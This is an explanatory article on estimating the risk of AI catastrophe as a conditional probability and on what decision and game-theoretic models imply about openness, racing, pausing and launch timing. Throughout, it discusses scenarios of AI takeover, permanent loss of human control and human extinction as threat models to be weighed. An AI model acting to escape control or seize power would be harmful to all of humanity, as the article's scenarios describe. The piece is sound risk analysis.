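# Modelling AI catastrophe as a conditional probability: what the models say about openness, secrecy and coordination

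## What it means to give AI catastrophe a conditional probability

Many people who build artificial intelligence believe that a sufficiently advanced system could cause a catastrophe, which may mean human extinction, the deaths of a large part of humanity, or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Companies and states are still trying to build such systems, so a developer that takes the danger seriously has to decide how to deal with its rivals. It can publish its research, code and finished models or keep them secret, and it can reveal its progress to rivals or hide it. It can also seek an agreement that everyone will slow down.

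Since 2013 researchers have studied this choice with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. The user of such a model starts with beliefs about the danger, the rivals and the prize, and works out which choice those beliefs support. The model therefore can't establish whether AI is dangerous. A central belief is the probability of a catastrophe given that somebody builds advanced AI. In the simplest models that probability is the same no matter who builds the AI, when or how. In others it depends on the builder's care or on the speed of the race, which can change the advice on openness.

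### Two probabilities

A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another one happens. Suppose a forecaster imagines 100 ways the years to 2040 could go, all equally likely. In 50 of them someone builds advanced AI, and in 10 of those 50 a catastrophe follows by 2040. The probability of an AI catastrophe by that date is then 10 in 100, or 10%. The probability of a catastrophe given that someone builds the AI is 10 in 50, or 20%. In symbols,

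P(catastrophe) = P(AI built) × P(catastrophe | AI built),

where the vertical bar reads "given". The equation holds because an AI catastrophe cannot happen without the AI. The last term is the conditional risk, or q for short.

A second forecaster might think advanced AI much less likely by 2040, say 12.5%, but much more dangerous, with q at 80%. Both forecasters would then put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. But they should give very different advice to a developer about to switch on its system, because the first thinks the chance of disaster is 20% and the second thinks it is 80%. The unconditional probability can also change when q does not. If the first forecaster comes to think it 90% likely that someone builds advanced AI by 2040, their probability of catastrophe rises from 10% to 18%, even though they think the AI is no more dangerous than before.

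### What people mean by "p(doom)"

In public, the number is usually called "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains the term as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and adds that some speakers mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. The term doesn't fix a date or a condition either. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists several possible meanings, including the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and the chance that we die shortly after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) or of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds them). The figures with only a deadline are unconditional, while those that start from the arrival of a certain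 kind of AI are versions of q.

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10% "within the next decade". (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend.) This figure is unconditional and has a clear event and deadline. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), Hubinger offered it as a personal view and called the risk from today's models low. Most of the 10% must therefore come from systems that nobody has built yet, and Hubinger's q for those systems must be higher than 10% if there is any doubt that they will arrive in time. A reader cannot tell from the post how much higher. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's words correctly but a few lines later restates them as a greater than 10%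 chance by 2030, which cuts the period from ten years to about four.

News reports attach the same estimate from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for work on neural networks, to different events. Fortune reported Hinton's 10–20% as the chance that AI systems take over, while The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* gives the same range as the chance of human extinction within three decades. A takeover need not kill everyone, so someone could reasonably give the two events quite different probabilities. Hinton told CNN, in a remark that Axios quotes, that "Anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess." When the BBC asked in September 2026 about a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, Hinton called it not unreasonable but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate, as NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*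 reports. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) puts Hinton's figure for extinction next to a 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for things going "really, really badly", a phrase that barely specifies an event.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, asks for an objective measure and a date. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project involving Tetlock in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI disasters of various sizes. They put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. The 2050 estimate can be compared with Hubinger's figure, because if AI kills everyone by 2036, it has also killed a billion people by 2050. The forecasters' number should therefore be larger than Hubinger's, but it is less than half the size. This gap is a real disagreement, not just a difference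 in definitions. The disagreement could be about when powerful AI will arrive or about q, and the two totals are not enough to tell which.

Some of the best-known warnings are openly conditional. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claim that everyone dies if labs build superhuman AI with present methods, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). That claim sets q close to 1 but leaves open whether anyone will build such an AI. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, likewise expects a permanent loss of control if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, according to Axios. Both conditions cover how people build the AI as well as whether they do.

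*Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a thread in which Yudkowsky objects that people with the same number may have wildly different models of the problem, and argues that the useful quantity is "action-conditional doom", the risk given a particular course of action. The post also suggests at least separating the risk of building superintelligence soon, with present techniques, from the risk all things considered. One commenter objects that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, so the first number may greatly overstate the danger, and people will then quote it as a forecast. This is a fair warning about any value of q, which applies only under its condition.

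Forecasters can answer conditional questions. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe, defined as the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years. Given slow progress in AI, the median estimate was 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Given rapid progress, it was 1% by 2030. Rapid progress may make AI more dangerous, but it also makes powerful AI more likely to arrive by 2030, which would raise the estimate even if q were the same in both scenarios.

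Even when the event, date and condition are precise, a single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) explains this with a die. You have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. Based on those sides, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3. But the true chance could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6, because the three hidden sides could all be blank or all have stars. Similarly, an expert who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 25% could be 25% certain of catastrophe and 75% certain of safety, or 0.1% certain of catastrophe, 0.3% certain of safety and ignorant about the remaining 99.6%. The ratio is one to three in both cases, so a model that takes q as a single number treats the two experts alike. This may be good enough for a developer that must act today, but the second expert has much more reason to wait for evidence.

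### From a probability to a choice

To use a probability in a decision, someone must also judge how good or bad each outcome would be. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player, counting everything that player cares about. The expected value of a choice is its average payoff, found by multiplying each possible payoff by its probability and adding the results. For example, the mathematician Timothy Gowers notes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves more than eight million lives in expectation, because more than eight billion people are at risk.

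The same arithmetic gives a developer a threshold, the highest risk at which building still looks better than holding back. People who agree about the risk can have different thresholds because they value the outcomes differently. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology's paper on its survey of national security professionals, reports that 61% of respondents put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above their own threshold for pushing on to keep American leadership in AI.

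A threshold would be enough for a developer without rivals, but when there are rivals, the result of holding back depends on what they do, so the analysis needs a few terms from game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Players can be stuck in an equilibrium that all of them dislike.

Two developers can each race or pause. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both pause and 1 if both race, and a developer that pauses while the other races gets 0. The payoff for racing while the other pauses is still to be specified.

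- If it is 4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, though both would prefer the 3 they could have had by pausing.
- If it is 2, the game is a stag hunt, after the hunters who can catch a stag only together but a hare alone. Each developer prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, and the developers' expectations of each other decide which one they reach.

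This difference matters for openness because, in the stag hunt, a developer that can see its rival pausing does better by pausing too. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would race unless a penalty or enforceable agreement stopped it. Beliefs about q can turn one game into the other, since a developer that fears causing a catastrophe itself expects to gain less from racing alone.

### What a developer can be open about

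"Openness" covers several things, and a developer can share some of them while withholding the rest.

- Capabilities and progress: how advanced its AI is and how fast it is improving. Capability disclosure lets rivals see whether they are ahead or behind without giving them the means to copy the AI.
- Research, code and weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Publication of any of these helps others to build AI themselves.
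- Safety methods: ways of testing, controlling and aligning AI. A rival that adopts them may run a lower risk if it wins.
- Goals: what the developer means to do with advanced AI if it gets there first. Rivals who can live with those goals, and believe the statement, have less to fear from losing.

Whether openness is wise depends on what is being shared, so Nick Bostrom's 2017 analysis treats each kind of information separately. A developer may have good reason to publish its safety methods and keep its weights secret. Even sharing safety methods can have a drawback, because a technique that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful and so speed up the race. The effect of disclosing capabilities is harder to predict, because news of a rival's progress can reassure a developer or frighten it into cutting corners on safety.

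### History

Formal work on the question goes back to a 2013 report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between teams that can save time by skimping on safety. Two years later, the founding of OpenAI made openness a practical matter. Its co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, told the journalist Steven Levy that they wanted AI to be widespread, and Altman said that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. He argued that many AIs in many hands would include the occasional bad actor, but that nothing could counteract a single, vastly more powerful AI that went wrong or fell to the wrong person. The Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) answered with a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the tests and is therefore faster. If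 Dr. Good publishes the designs before the testing is done, Dr. Amoral downloads them and switches the machine on. The post granted that sharing makes sense if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, since the main danger is then an owner with too much power, but it objected to sharing if AI might leap ahead and escape control. Neither side wrote down a model, but the objection assumes that q is higher for Dr. Amoral than for Dr. Good. In 2026 economists returned to formal models of the race and asked, among other things, how much developers must be able to see of each other's work before they can stop or slow down together.

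## The model with a fixed probability and what follows from it

In the fixed-probability model, q is the same no matter who builds advanced AI, or when or how they build it. A developer can therefore change the total risk only by changing the chance that anyone builds it at all.

### The formula and the break-even risk

Let A be the event that somebody builds advanced AI, and let x be a developer's strategy, such as publishing its research or keeping it secret. The strategy may change the probability of A, written P_x(A), but it leaves q alone. So

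P_x(catastrophe) = q × P_x(A).

Choosing between strategies also takes payoffs. Let W be the payoff if somebody builds AI and it is safe, D the payoff if it causes a catastrophe, and S the payoff if nobody builds it. Building AI gives W with probability 1 − q and D with probability q, so on average it gives (1 − q)W + qD. This is better than S when

q < (W − S) / (W − D).

The right-hand side is the break-even risk. The top of the fraction is what the world gains from safe AI, and the bottom is the difference between the best outcome and the worst. If W is 100, S is 60 and D is 0, the break-even risk is 40%. At that risk, building AI gives 60 on average, the same as going without. Multiplying every payoff by ten, or adding 50 to each, does not change the break-even risk, so D can be set to zero, which simplifies the formula to 1 − S/W.

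The formula assumes that safe AI is better than no AI. Someone who doubts this has a break-even risk of zero and should not accept any danger. The break-even risk is close to 100% for someone who thinks the world without AI is nearly as bad as a catastrophe.

The average payoff of a strategy, allowing for the chance that nobody builds AI, is

S + P_x(A) × (W − D) × (break-even risk − q).

The strategy appears in this expression only through P_x(A). Anything that makes AI more likely therefore helps if q is below the break-even risk and does harm if q is above it.

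### Openness when AI is certain and when it is not

Suppose q is 10%, and publishing a body of research would raise the chance that somebody builds advanced AI from 60% to 80%. The risk of catastrophe then rises from 6% to 8%, which is the same one-third increase as in the chance of AI. With the payoffs above, the average payoff also rises, from 78 to 84, so publication is worth it despite the added risk. If q were 50%, the same publication would raise the risk from 30% to 40% and lower the average payoff from 54 to 52.

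Now suppose that somebody will build advanced AI whatever this developer does. Then P_x(A) is 1 for every strategy, and the risk is q whether the developer publishes its work or keeps it secret. The developer can still influence when AI arrives and who benefits from it, and may care a great deal about both. Altman's fear of a single, overwhelmingly powerful AI in the wrong hands is partly about who benefits, and that part still applies in this model. The objection that Dr. Amoral will download the designs fails, because Dr. Amoral's machine is no more likely to go wrong than Dr. Good's. Anyone who thinks it is more likely to go wrong is rejecting the assumption that q is constant.

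If AI is certain to be built, a developer that holds back gets a world in which a rival has built it, rather than S, the world without AI. The choice between two rivals therefore needs a separate analysis.

AI companies often appeal to something like this certainty. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, lists the thought that "if we don't do it, then someone else will" among the likely reasons why companies press on despite a danger their own leaders acknowledge. He thinks this explains their choice but doesn't excuse it, since a company that reasons this way behaves like a player who always defects in a prisoner's dilemma. In the model, the argument also requires P_x(A) to stay at 1, or extremely close to it, when the company withdraws. If withdrawal lowered the chance of advanced AI from 100% to 95% and q were 10%, the risk would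 fall by half a percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that is 40 million lives in expectation. Withdrawal would also lower the chance of the benefits, so the model doesn't automatically imply that the company should withdraw, but the company can't claim that its choice makes no difference to the risk.

### The cost of delay

So far AI has been the only danger. The world also faces a continuing risk from such things as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and safe AI might reduce it. Suppose the hazard rate from these other dangers is 0.2% a year and safe AI would end them completely. With q at 10%, humanity's chance of surviving both AI and the wait for it is

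(1 − 0.002)^t × 0.9,

where t is the number of years before somebody builds the AI. That chance is 90% if it happens now, 88.2% after ten years and 81.4% after fifty. Humanity runs the one-time risk of 10% in every case, and waiting only adds other risks on top. Refusing to build AI at all isn't safe either. The other dangers alone add up to 10% in about 53 years, so over any longer period the world has a better chance of surviving if it builds AI now.

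Waiting also postpones whatever good AI would do. If q is constant, a developer who is sure that AI is coming therefore has two reasons to want it soon, and publication that speeds up the field looks attractive. But this conclusion is sensitive to small changes in q. In the example, a year's delay would be justified if it lowered q from 10% to about 9.8%.

*Differential Technological Development: Some Early Thinking*, an essay by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, contains a model of nearly this form. Its numbers come from a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, where the median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, including 5 percentage points from advanced AI. The model spreads the other 14 points evenly over the years from 2015 to 2100 and assumes that safe AI makes the non-AI risk negligible once it arrives. Getting AI one year sooner therefore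 removes about 0.16 percentage points of non-AI risk, and getting it five years sooner removes about 0.82.

If the risk from AI stayed at 5% regardless of when AI arrived, every speed-up would make humanity safer. Because a speed-up might raise that risk, the essay calculates how much it would have to rise to cancel the gain. For a five-year speed-up, it would have to rise by about a sixth, from 5% to roughly 5.8%. As one guess at the real effect, the essay supposes that 20 more years of safety research would halve the AI risk. Each year of speed-up would then add an average of 0.125 percentage points of AI risk and remove 0.16 points of other risk, so going faster would be slightly safer.

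The result depends heavily on the ratio between the two kinds of risk. If AI is ten times as dangerous as everything else combined, a one-year speed-up does net harm if it raises the AI risk by more than 0.12% of its value. The essay also warns that other technological risks won't be spread evenly over the century, that AI may not remove them, and that there is little reason to trust the survey's estimates. The survey's 5% is unconditional, so it equals q only if advanced AI is certain to arrive by 2100.

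Many people who worry about AI think extinction from other causes is much less likely than the survey's respondents did. A reply to the LessWrong post *On extinction risk over time and AI* calls the risk of literal extinction from anything except AI vanishingly small for the foreseeable future, because even a disaster that wrecked civilisation would probably leave survivors. If that is right, waiting adds little extinction risk, so the case for speed has to rest on the benefits of AI, and the size of those benefits depends on whose welfare counts.

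### People now alive

The largest background risk to a living person is death from ordinary causes. Nick Bostrom's influential and much criticised calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) covers only the interests of people who already exist, about 170,000 of whom die every day. Bostrom thinks developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient than like Russian roulette, in which anyone who declines to play is safe.

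His first model allows two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, new medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Measured in years of life, W is 1,400, S is 40 and D is 0, so the break-even risk is

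1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%.

This is the risk above which launching would shorten the average life. Bostrom doesn't present it as a risk that the world ought to accept, and he writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The number also depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average remaining life, bringing it to 60, the break-even risk falls to 33.3%. It rises to 66.7% if those 60 years are also twice as good as life today.

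The same assumptions give a formula for the best time to launch. If q never changes, a person alive today who must wait t years for the launch can expect to live

40 + e^(−t/40) × [1,400 × (1 − q) − 40] years.

The factor e^(−t/40) is the chance of still being alive at the launch, and it shrinks as t grows. Launching immediately is best if the bracket is positive, and never launching is best if it is negative, so a temporary pause is never the best choice in this version. When q is 50%, launching today gives 700 years on average, while launching in ten years gives about 554. Bostrom's own results for the case without safety progress follow the same pattern, with immediate launch best at every risk he tries from 1% to 95% and never launching best at 99%.

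His later models relax these assumptions. If safety work reduces the risk over time, waiting can be better than launching immediately. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best launch date is 9.4 years away. The risk is still almost 19% then, but the deaths during another year of waiting would outweigh the added safety. The longest waits occur when the initial risk is very high and progress is fairly slow, because very fast progress soon makes the launch safe enough, and almost no progress leaves little to gain from waiting.

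If people value each year of life 3% less than the one before it, most of the 1,400 years count for very little, and the break-even risk for a constant q drops from 97% to about 44%. If life after superintelligence is also assumed to be twice as good, the break-even risk rises, and immediate launch is again best at a risk of 50%, though not at 80%. Bostrom also tries a mild form of risk aversion, in which each additional year of life is worth somewhat less than the last. This lengthens many of the waits but doesn't change the answers at 50% and 80% for a constant q.

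The most detailed versions of the model separate the time before artificial general intelligence exists from the time between its completion and its release. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after completion, when researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them. The best pause at that stage usually lasts from a few months to a few years. Sometimes the best plan is to speed up development to reach that stage sooner. In a scenario where the technology is five years away and launching it today would carry a 20% risk, the best plan is to launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule, after a pause. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If safety tests are available, the best plan is to adjust the launch date to the results, launching sooner after good ones and later after bad ones.

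People now alive also have different interests. The old and the sick may not survive a long wait, and people with hard lives have less to lose, so by this reasoning they should want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best launch date for the world as a whole earlier.

### When extra wealth matters less and less

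These results depend mostly on longer life. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) starts from economic growth instead and gets far lower break-even risks in many cases. In his first model, AI raises consumption growth to 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a small chance δ of human extinction. Because the risk continues, society has to decide how long to use the AI.

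Using the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is below 10% divided by δ. In the United States that value is about six, because people's choices imply that a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. With δ at 1%, society should continue until the value rises to ten. How long this takes depends on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as consumption rises. At a risk aversion of 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Society then uses the AI for 40 years, consumption grows 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction reaches one in three. At a risk aversion of 2, society stops after four and a half years, when consumption is up 57% and the total risk of extinction is 4%.

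If δ is 2% instead, the dividing line falls to five. The value of life is already above that, so society should not use the AI at all. Jones says he made up both values of δ. The exercise is still useful because few people could say with confidence whether the yearly risk is 1% or 2%, and in the logarithmic case that difference changes the answer from using AI for 40 years to not using it.

His second model is a direct case of the fixed-probability model. Society either adopts AI and immediately runs a fixed, one-time risk of extinction, or does without AI for good. The break-even risk is 1 − S/W, where S is welfare without AI and W is welfare with safe AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the break-even risk for two kinds of growth, with and without a halving of the death rate.

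| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Infinite consumption is worth little in the lower rows because well-being has an upper limit when risk aversion is above 1, and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it. A longer life adds more years at that level, so its value isn't limited in the same way. Jones writes that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". This difference between consumption and longer life also explains much of the gap between his cautious results and Bostrom's 97.1%, which comes from a thirty-five-fold increase in life expectancy.

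Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are more cautious. They ask what a hypothetical planner acting for all of humanity would do about transformative AI, meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people. With what they consider realistic risk aversion, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the danger and might prefer not to develop the technology at all if some extinction risk remained. That preference reverses only if well-being can rise without limit as consumption grows, and even then the planner would pay heavily for safety. Much of the disagreement over how much risk is worth taking is therefore about the value of great wealth and long life.

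### Future generations

People who count future generations usually conclude that almost no extinction risk is acceptable. The model supports this conclusion under certain conditions. Suppose all that matters is whether humanity has a long and good future, and that this future would be equally large and good with or without AI. If humanity has a 90% chance of reaching it without AI, and safe AI would make it certain, then S is 90% of W and the break-even risk is 10%. If the chance without AI is 99%, the break-even risk is 1%. The number of future people cancels out of S/W. Counting them still lowers the break-even risk, because the gains to people now alive, such as cures and extra decades of life, are tiny compared with the value of a long future.

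Jones finds a similar result if AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives. The break-even risk then falls towards zero as society gives more weight to the future. If AI also halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future can instead push the break-even risk above 90%, even at a risk aversion of 3, because every later generation enjoys the longer lives and their gains add up. He illustrates this with a simple case in which the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live. A planner who counts everybody equally would then accept a risk of up to 50%. Whether caring about the distant future leads to caution therefore depends partly on whether AI would make future lives longer or better, or would only make the present generation richer.

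Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of the 2026 paper, though he was one of the first to stress their importance. He recalls his 2003 argument that, if they count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers existential risk. That argument supports slowing AI development only if q falls with time. If q is constant, delay cannot lower the risk from AI, so a person who cares only about the distant future has no more reason to pause than anyone else, and the choice is still between building soon and never building.

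### Risking everyone's lives

Häggström's objection begins with a taxi approaching a drawbridge that has started to open. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström grants that advanced AI offers much more than five minutes, but argues that the stakes are far higher, that nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk, and that AI developers, unlike the taxi driver, don't ask the people they put at risk.

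Häggström doesn't insist on zero risk, since even crossing a street has some minute chance of setting off a global disaster. But he points out that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, which is a lot for a single product. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. Häggström declines to give a figure, but says his is far below the present risk, which he judges to be at least 10%. He says developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system.

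He also warns against applying such a figure to one release at a time. If each new model carries a 2% risk, humanity will more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. *On extinction risk over time and AI* extends the argument to every technology that might end the world, arguing that a society willing to take such a gamble once will find reasons to take it again until it loses. The post allows for exceptions if AI would lower the total risk of extinction or prevent something worse, such as permanent totalitarian rule. The reply quoted earlier objects that a successful superintelligence could make the world safe enough to end the series of gambles. The fixed-probability model also treats building advanced AI as a single event with a lasting result. If the danger returns with every new system, q for a single release badly understates the risk society is accepting.

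In *Full speed ahead!*, a direct response to Bostrom, Häggström objects mainly to what the calculation omits. It ignores future generations, whom many living people care about. It also measures people's interests mostly by the length and quality of their lives, whereas most people would reject even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. This second objection fits into the model. A person who would refuse a 1% risk must think that life without superintelligence is worth at least 99% as much as the life superintelligence offers, so Bostrom's payoffs are wrong for that person. Häggström calls it paternalism to impose the gamble on the grounds that people misjudge what such a life would be worth to them.

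Changing the payoffs doesn't answer the complaint about consent. Someone could accept the arithmetic for their own life and still deny that a company has the right to make the same bet for eight billion others. Häggström accepts that medical-style informed consent won't work, because giving every individual a veto would effectively ban any project that affects many people. In his 2025 paper he asks instead for democratic approval, won in elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In the response to Bostrom he sets the minimum at a solid majority of the world's population.

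## What must be true for the probability to be constant

For q to be constant, it must be the same for every developer and at every date. The world must also run the risk only once, and it must be impossible to learn more about the danger beforehand. These assumptions can fail separately, and the advice on openness depends on which one fails.

### Who builds the AI

If the builder doesn't matter, the probability of catastrophe given that developer i builds advanced AI is q for every i. Yudkowsky and Soares put this assumption in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It is most plausible if the danger comes from the techniques that all developers use. The leading companies train broadly similar models, hire from one another and can copy any safety method a rival publishes. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, a conscientious company may do no better than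 a careless one.

Anyone who joins an AI company to make the technology safer has to reject this assumption, at least in part. Suppose, to use an example from online debates about Anthropic, that an employee there puts the risk at 15% if Anthropic builds artificial general intelligence and at 30% if another company does. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of building it first, the overall risk is 25%, compared with 30% if Anthropic had stayed out. But an extra competitor may make the others hurry. If Anthropic's presence raises every company's risk by a fifth, to 18% and 36%, the overall risk is back at 30%.

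There is also a problem with treating 15% and 30% as alternatives, because the other company may build its own AI after Anthropic has succeeded. If its risk is still 30%, and independent of Anthropic's, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.85 × 0.70 = 40.5%,

which is worse than if the other company had built AI alone. Let s be the chance that Anthropic's safe AI stops the other company or makes its AI harmless. The total risk is then 0.15 + 0.85 × (1 − s) × 0.30, which is below 30% only if s is more than about 41%. Anthropic wouldn't necessarily need a monopoly. If its example, or regulation that it helped to shape, halved the later company's risk to 15%, the total would be about 28%. The employee's case therefore depends heavily on what happens after the first success.

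When q depends on the builder, publication can change the risk even if somebody is certain to build AI. If Anthropic published research that cut its chance of winning from one in three to one in five, the risk in the simple race would rise from 25% to 27%. If the other company published research that helped Anthropic catch up, the risk would fall. In the fixed-probability model, these two publications have the same effect. That model also leaves out any effect of rivals' progress on a developer's safety effort.

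### When it is built

For q to be constant, it must be the same whether somebody builds the AI next year or in thirty years. This could be roughly true if safety research achieves little until the system exists, because ten more years of preparation would then make little difference. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after the system is built. Delay may also create new dangers. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, names war and a "hardware overhang", a build-up of computing power that could let AI improve abruptly when development resumes.

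Most supporters of a slowdown think q falls with time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that delaying superintelligence would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems it raises. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have carried a risk of about 50%, and that each further year of alignment research lowers the risk by about one percentage point. Returns may diminish as researchers solve the easier problems, but more people are joining the field, and their experiments become more relevant as AI gets closer to its final form. He guesses that these effects roughly cancel out, so the risk falls in a straight line.

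McAleese also points out that the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI this century already assumes a serious effort to reduce the danger. Without that effort, he thinks, the figure would be far higher. A published estimate of AI risk may therefore include a forecast of safety work, in which case using it to decide whether that work is necessary would be circular.

The condition under which delay pays follows from the survival formula used earlier. Let h be the hazard rate from everything except AI, and let q(t) be the risk if somebody builds AI after t years. If safe AI ends the other dangers, humanity's chance of surviving is

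e^(−ht) × (1 − q(t)).

Waiting a little longer raises this chance if q falls by more than h × (1 − q) a year. The factor 1 − q is needed because avoiding other dangers only helps if humanity then survives the AI. With h at 0.2% a year and q at 50%, any fall greater than 0.1 percentage points a year justifies waiting, and McAleese's guess is ten times that. If the only other dangers were natural ones, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, a year's delay would add about 0.0001 percentage points of risk, so the case for waiting would be overwhelming.

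Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) uses the same condition to find when the waiting should stop. Suppose q falls by a constant proportion r each year. The best moment to launch is when r × q equals h × (1 − q), which gives

q = h / (h + r).

If the risk falls by 10% of its value each year and the background hazard is 0.1% a year, the best time to launch is when q has fallen to about 1%. If q starts at 50%, this means waiting 39 years, which raises humanity's chance of survival from 50% to about 95%. If r is zero, the threshold is 100%, because waiting never helps when q is constant.

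Developers may use different values of h. Binder notes that a government under threat of nuclear war cares about its own survival as well as humanity's, so it should be willing to launch an AI at a higher risk. If it puts its own chance of destruction at 1% a year, its threshold is about 9%. A new safety technique that cuts q from 12% to 8% could lead this government to launch, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until q falls to 1%. Binder concludes that spreading safety techniques may sometimes increase the danger. This happens only if, without the technique, the government would have waited until the risk fell below 8%, or a safer developer would have launched first.

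Time alone does nothing to make AI safe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. In the main scenario, 18 months of full-speed development take the company from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. The company can instead put all its computing power into safety first and follow the same development path later. Its computing power quadruples in a year, so if it starts a year late, it needs only an eighth of the total, instead of half, to keep up the original pace, and the rest can go to safety.

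Gan asks whether such a plan can keep the monthly risk below roughly 1% without delaying any milestone by more than a year. No plan can meet both limits if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. At the lowest productivity that allows such a plan to meet them, the total risk is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. The 75% and the other main inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, so it is hard to say what a year's delay is worth.

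The same uncertainty applies to publishing research. On McAleese's numbers, research that brings AI forward by three years adds about three percentage points to q and, with h at 0.2%, removes only about 0.3 points of other risk. Publishing a safety method could instead reduce the risk by making q fall faster.

### One draw or several

So far the arrival of advanced AI has counted as one event. If n developers each build it and each runs an independent risk q, all of them succeed safely with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

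1 − (1 − q)^n.

If three developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total probability of catastrophe is 27.1%. With ten developers, it is 65%. The total is much lower if they all succeed or fail for the same reason. For example, there might be a 10% chance that present methods cannot align a superintelligence, in which case every attempt ends in catastrophe, and a 90% chance that they work well enough for everyone. The total is then 10% for any number of developers.

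| Risk for each developer | Three developers, one shared cause | Three developers, independent causes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 27.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 87.5% |

Developers' risks are probably partly correlated. For example, there might be a 20% chance that alignment is hard, in which case each developer independently has a 50% chance of failing. If alignment is easy, nobody fails. Each developer's risk is again 10%, but the chance that at least one of three developers fails is 17.5%, and this chance cannot exceed 20% however many developers join.

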